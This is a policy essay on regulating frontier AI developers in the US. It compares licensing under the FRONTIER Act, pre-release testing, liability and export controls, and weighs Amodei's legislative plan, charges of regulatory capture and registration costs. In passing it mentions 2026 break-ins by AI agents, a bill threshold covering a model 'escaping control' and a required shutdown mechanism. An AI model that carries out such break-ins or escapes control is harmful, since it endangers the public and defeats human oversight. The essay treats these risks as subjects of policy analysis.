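The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would license the auditors of AI developers. An under secretary of commerce would license competing organisations to carry out the assessments, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, points out that the government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose work proved unreliable. The bill's duties would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

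The idea resembles an earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how they would work. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private firms would turn it into tests and requirements, and developers would choose which firm regulates them. This would spare the government from writing technical rules that soon go out of date, but developers may choose the most lenient firm unless the government checks the firms' results.

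### Testing before release

An audit of a company's procedures may miss what its newest model can do. The federal government has moved towards testing models directly, so far only with developers' consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give agencies access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Agencies use classified tests of a model's cyberattack abilities to decide whether it qualifies. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report*. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July, would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

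The usefulness of testing depends on how capable the tester is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a proposal for compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the federal centre for AI testing. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If the centre had too few staff to finish on time, models could be released without a completed evaluation.

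A deeper problem, according to Guha and colleagues, is that crash tests work because they imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use to imitate. Tests can reveal particular dangers, but they can't show that a model is safe for every use its customers will find.

### Licensing and approval

The modern case for licensing took shape in 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation*: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement. A company might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. It would get the development licence only after securing its systems against theft and assessing the risks. They admitted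 that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law, and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft:

1. Before training a model above a large compute threshold, the developer applies for authorisation. It supplies a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of its security measures.
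2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document setting out how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

Aviation's safety record makes it an attractive example for AI regulation. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in US commercial aviation from 2010 until the report appeared, with over ten million flights a year. But that count leaves out two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. An AI regulator with fewer experts than the company it regulates will be tempted to rely on that company's staff in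 the same way.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that developers might use models internally without approval, that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to show that a model meets them, and that a compute threshold may cover the wrong models. It therefore proposes preparing for approval, beginning with better evaluations and better ways to track computing power.

Guha and colleagues doubted that licensing would work. Developers update their models constantly, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but each does a narrow job. The agency's median review time for standard drug applications was 10.1 months in 2018, long enough for a leading AI model to become outdated. Guha and colleagues also feared that small developers could not afford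 the licensing process, and that established companies would lobby to keep it demanding.

Guha and colleagues compared the alarm over AI with a 2010 panic over synthetic biology, when the predicted disasters did not happen. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that comparison less reassuring, at least for cyberattacks, and strengthen the case for some power to stop a model. But capable models have since been trained with less computing power, which makes the compute threshold in *Certified Safe* look weaker and makes it harder to say in advance which models need a licence.

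The FRONTIER Act would take a middle course by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", without requiring approval for every model. Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier, when an evaluator finds a gap in a company's safeguards. A second bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working way to shut them down. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December.

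### Liability and export controls

Liability requires no specialist regulator. If a model injures someone, the victim can sue, and the prospect of paying damages makes the developer more careful. Families have already sued chatbot companies over suicides. Courts can also force a company to produce internal documents that no regulator has seen.

Liability works poorly for very large harms. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets trains a model that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $50 million, so precautions costing up to that amount are worthwhile if they remove the risk. But the developer can lose only what it has:

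expected loss to the developer = 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

Liability alone therefore gives it no financial reason to spend more than $2 million. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Registration helps with neither problem, although a record of owners and addresses makes it easier to start a lawsuit.

Export controls can stop a product immediately. In June 2026 the Trump administration used them to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

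The government had thus taken two leading models off the public market in the same month that it issued an executive order disclaiming any requirement for approval before release. A licensing law would at least have set out the grounds for such a decision and a way to appeal. Chip controls are more conventional, but companies design around them. When the United States restricted exports of its fastest AI chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just below the limit.

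### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come to regard transparency laws and chip controls as too weak. Amodei writes that safety advocates, Anthropic included, pursued such measures because nothing stronger seemed possible. On 30 November 2026 he published five principles for federal legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

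- Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

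States could pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the federal ones would still be liable for the harm they caused.

The plan goes well beyond a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices earlier in the autumn. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge to do so. The danger would have to be foreseeable and close, and involve losses above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the draft would not cover a model likely to kill only a few people.

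The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the company would revise that part, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. The blogger thezvi was not satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a weak draft shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

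Other critics think Anthropic wants too much regulation, and for the wrong reasons. In August David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, attacked an earlier idea for a testing body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or its leading companies, controls the rules meant to restrain it. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative opinion site Hot Air, makes the same charge against the November plan itself, arguing that the outside evaluators would largely come from a network of organisations tied to Anthropic, its investors and its founders.

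The plan is evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants rules that burden only its rivals. The waiting period would most hurt companies that rely on their newest models for research, as the leaders do. A company that finished a much stronger model every six months would spend between a third and a half of each cycle waiting to use it. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days for itself, which suggests that it finds the longer one burdensome. Its June framework, on which the draft bill was based, would also have exempted companies that earned no more than $500 million a year from AI and spent no more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

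The concern about evaluators is more serious, and it applies whatever anyone's motives are. Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers or received money from them. As a precedent, Guha and colleagues cite Pymetrics, a company that sells AI hiring tools and had built its own audit software. It worked with a political strategy firm to win support for New York City's law requiring audits of such tools.

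Anthropic proposed part of the remedy in its June framework, which would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Congress could add public funding and bar evaluators from holding shares in any developer. If the final bill let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, it would be hard to rebut the charge of capture.

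A third group of critics wants the government to go further. Representative Greg Casar says slowing development is not enough, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei considers a ban or pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

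### Is registration the cheapest first step?

Hadfield argues that a government can set up a register without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Leading scientists strongly disagree about the danger, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. A register would collect technical details without requiring tests or a particular safety standard. Its staff would learn about the technology from the filings and could then better advise on what should come next.

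Guha and colleagues argue that registration is harder than it looks, because someone has to check the filings and pursue those who don't file. Nearly 55 per cent of a sample of US clinical trials broke federal reporting rules, even though penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day. Officials avoided punishing anyone. Guha and colleagues would create a register only if missing information is preventing the government from making a useful decision.

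The objection is strongest against a broad register. Guha and colleagues had in mind the more than 120,000 models then on Hugging Face, whereas New York expects to deal with a handful of companies. A narrow register costs little to run but provides little new information, since anyone who follows the industry could name most of those companies. Incident reports give a regulator more information for not much more money. The best first step is probably to require both registration and incident reports, so that the regulator knows whom to contact when a report arrives.

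### Does a register grow into a licence?

Some supporters of registration hope it will lead to further regulation. Hadfield describes the register as a "seed crystal" for any later agencies that the evidence supports. She adds that if buyers' software checked a model's registration every time it called the model, suspending the registration would work as an "off-switch". A regulator that can switch off a model because it is dangerous has most of the power of a licensing authority. China's filing system for generative AI has also ended up close to licensing.

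Governments usually give regulators new powers in response to disasters. *Certified Safe* describes how more than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking a medicine that contained a chemical used in antifreeze. The next year, Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling new drugs. It strengthened the law in 1962 after another drug, thalidomide, caused birth defects. A serious AI disaster would lead to similar demands for new powers, with or without a register. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that a government can also block a model without a register.

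A register makes a later licensing law easier to run, but New York's legislature would first have to vote to let DIGIT refuse a truthful filing.

### Does a listing look like approval?

A customer who sees a company on an official list may assume that somebody has checked its products. An incomplete list can also mislead people. US Customs and Border Protection at first left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its public AI inventory, so anyone relying on it would have thought the agency didn't use such a system. Guha and colleagues add that disclosure rules can give politicians an easy way to look active without dealing with the harm.

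A plain warning helps prevent people from mistaking registration for endorsement. Arms manufacturers must register with the US State Department, which states that registration "does not grant any export or temporary import rights or privileges". A manufacturer still needs a licence for most exports. New York could print a similar warning above its list of registered companies and forbid them from advertising their registration as an endorsement.

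Audits and licences carry a greater risk of false assurance than registration does, because they are supposed to involve an assessment. Few people would trust a chatbot with their medical records because its maker had registered with the state, but they might if an auditor had certified it. The political risk is harder to remove, but a legislature can reduce it by setting a date to review whether the register has led to any decision that the regulator couldn't have made before.

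### Does registration favour large firms?

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If eight registrants split New York's costs equally, each would pay about $1.3 million, which is 0.26 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.0026 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. Guha and colleagues also worry that heavy filing duties would discourage the researchers and open-source developers who produce much of the public's knowledge about AI.

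New York exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from registration, which removes most of the unfairness to smaller companies. Some unfairness remains between large companies, but the state could remove it by dividing the costs in proportion to revenue. Licensing is far more likely than registration to entrench the leading companies. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion. Much of that pays for research that a company would have to do anyway, but few start-ups can raise such a sum and then wait for permission to sell.

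### Choosing tools for two regulators

Suppose a regulator has ten staff, none of whom can test a model. If each works 220 days a year, it has 2,200 staff-days to spend. It supervises eight large developers, which together release 20 important models a year. Its work might look like this:

| Task | Assumption | Staff-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the register and look for missing companies | 48 companies, 5 days each | 240 |
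| Investigate incident reports | 100 reports, 5 days each | 500 |
| Read frameworks and audit reports | 8 developers, 30 days each | 240 |
| Supervise auditors | 5 firms, 60 days each | 300 |
| Test models before release | 20 models, 4 testers for 30 days each | 2,400 |

The first four tasks take 1,280 days, which leaves time for emergencies and court cases. Testing would take more time than the whole staff has, even if they knew how to do it.

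This regulator should start with registration and incident reports, and accept reports from victims and employees as well as developers. It should add annual audits only if it can assign the auditors itself and pay them from a fund that all the developers pay into. Existing liability law should stay in place, since it costs the regulator nothing. For emergencies, the regulator needs the power to ask a court to halt a model based on an auditor's findings, and the threshold for doing so should be lower than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.

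A registration office with ten staff should not take on licensing. It would either approve applications it had not understood or delay every release, and after an accident a company could cite a careless approval in its defence.

A second regulator has the same duties but can also evaluate models. The 2,400 days of testing require about 11 full-time specialists, plus computing power and secure premises. A national government can afford this, but most states probably can't. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors.

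This regulator should test the most capable models before release and have the power to delay one that fails. It should also be able to extend its deadline when a test produces alarming results, so that a developer can't release the model just because time ran out. It should place evaluators inside the companies because employees may already have been using a model for months before a pre-release test.

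Even the second regulator should be selective about what it licenses. It could reasonably require a developer to protect its model weights against theft before training a very powerful model, because security specialists already know how to test such defences. But evaluators don't yet have reliable tests for whether a general-purpose model is safe for every use. Until they do, the regulator should block models when it has specific evidence of danger, without certifying the rest as safe.
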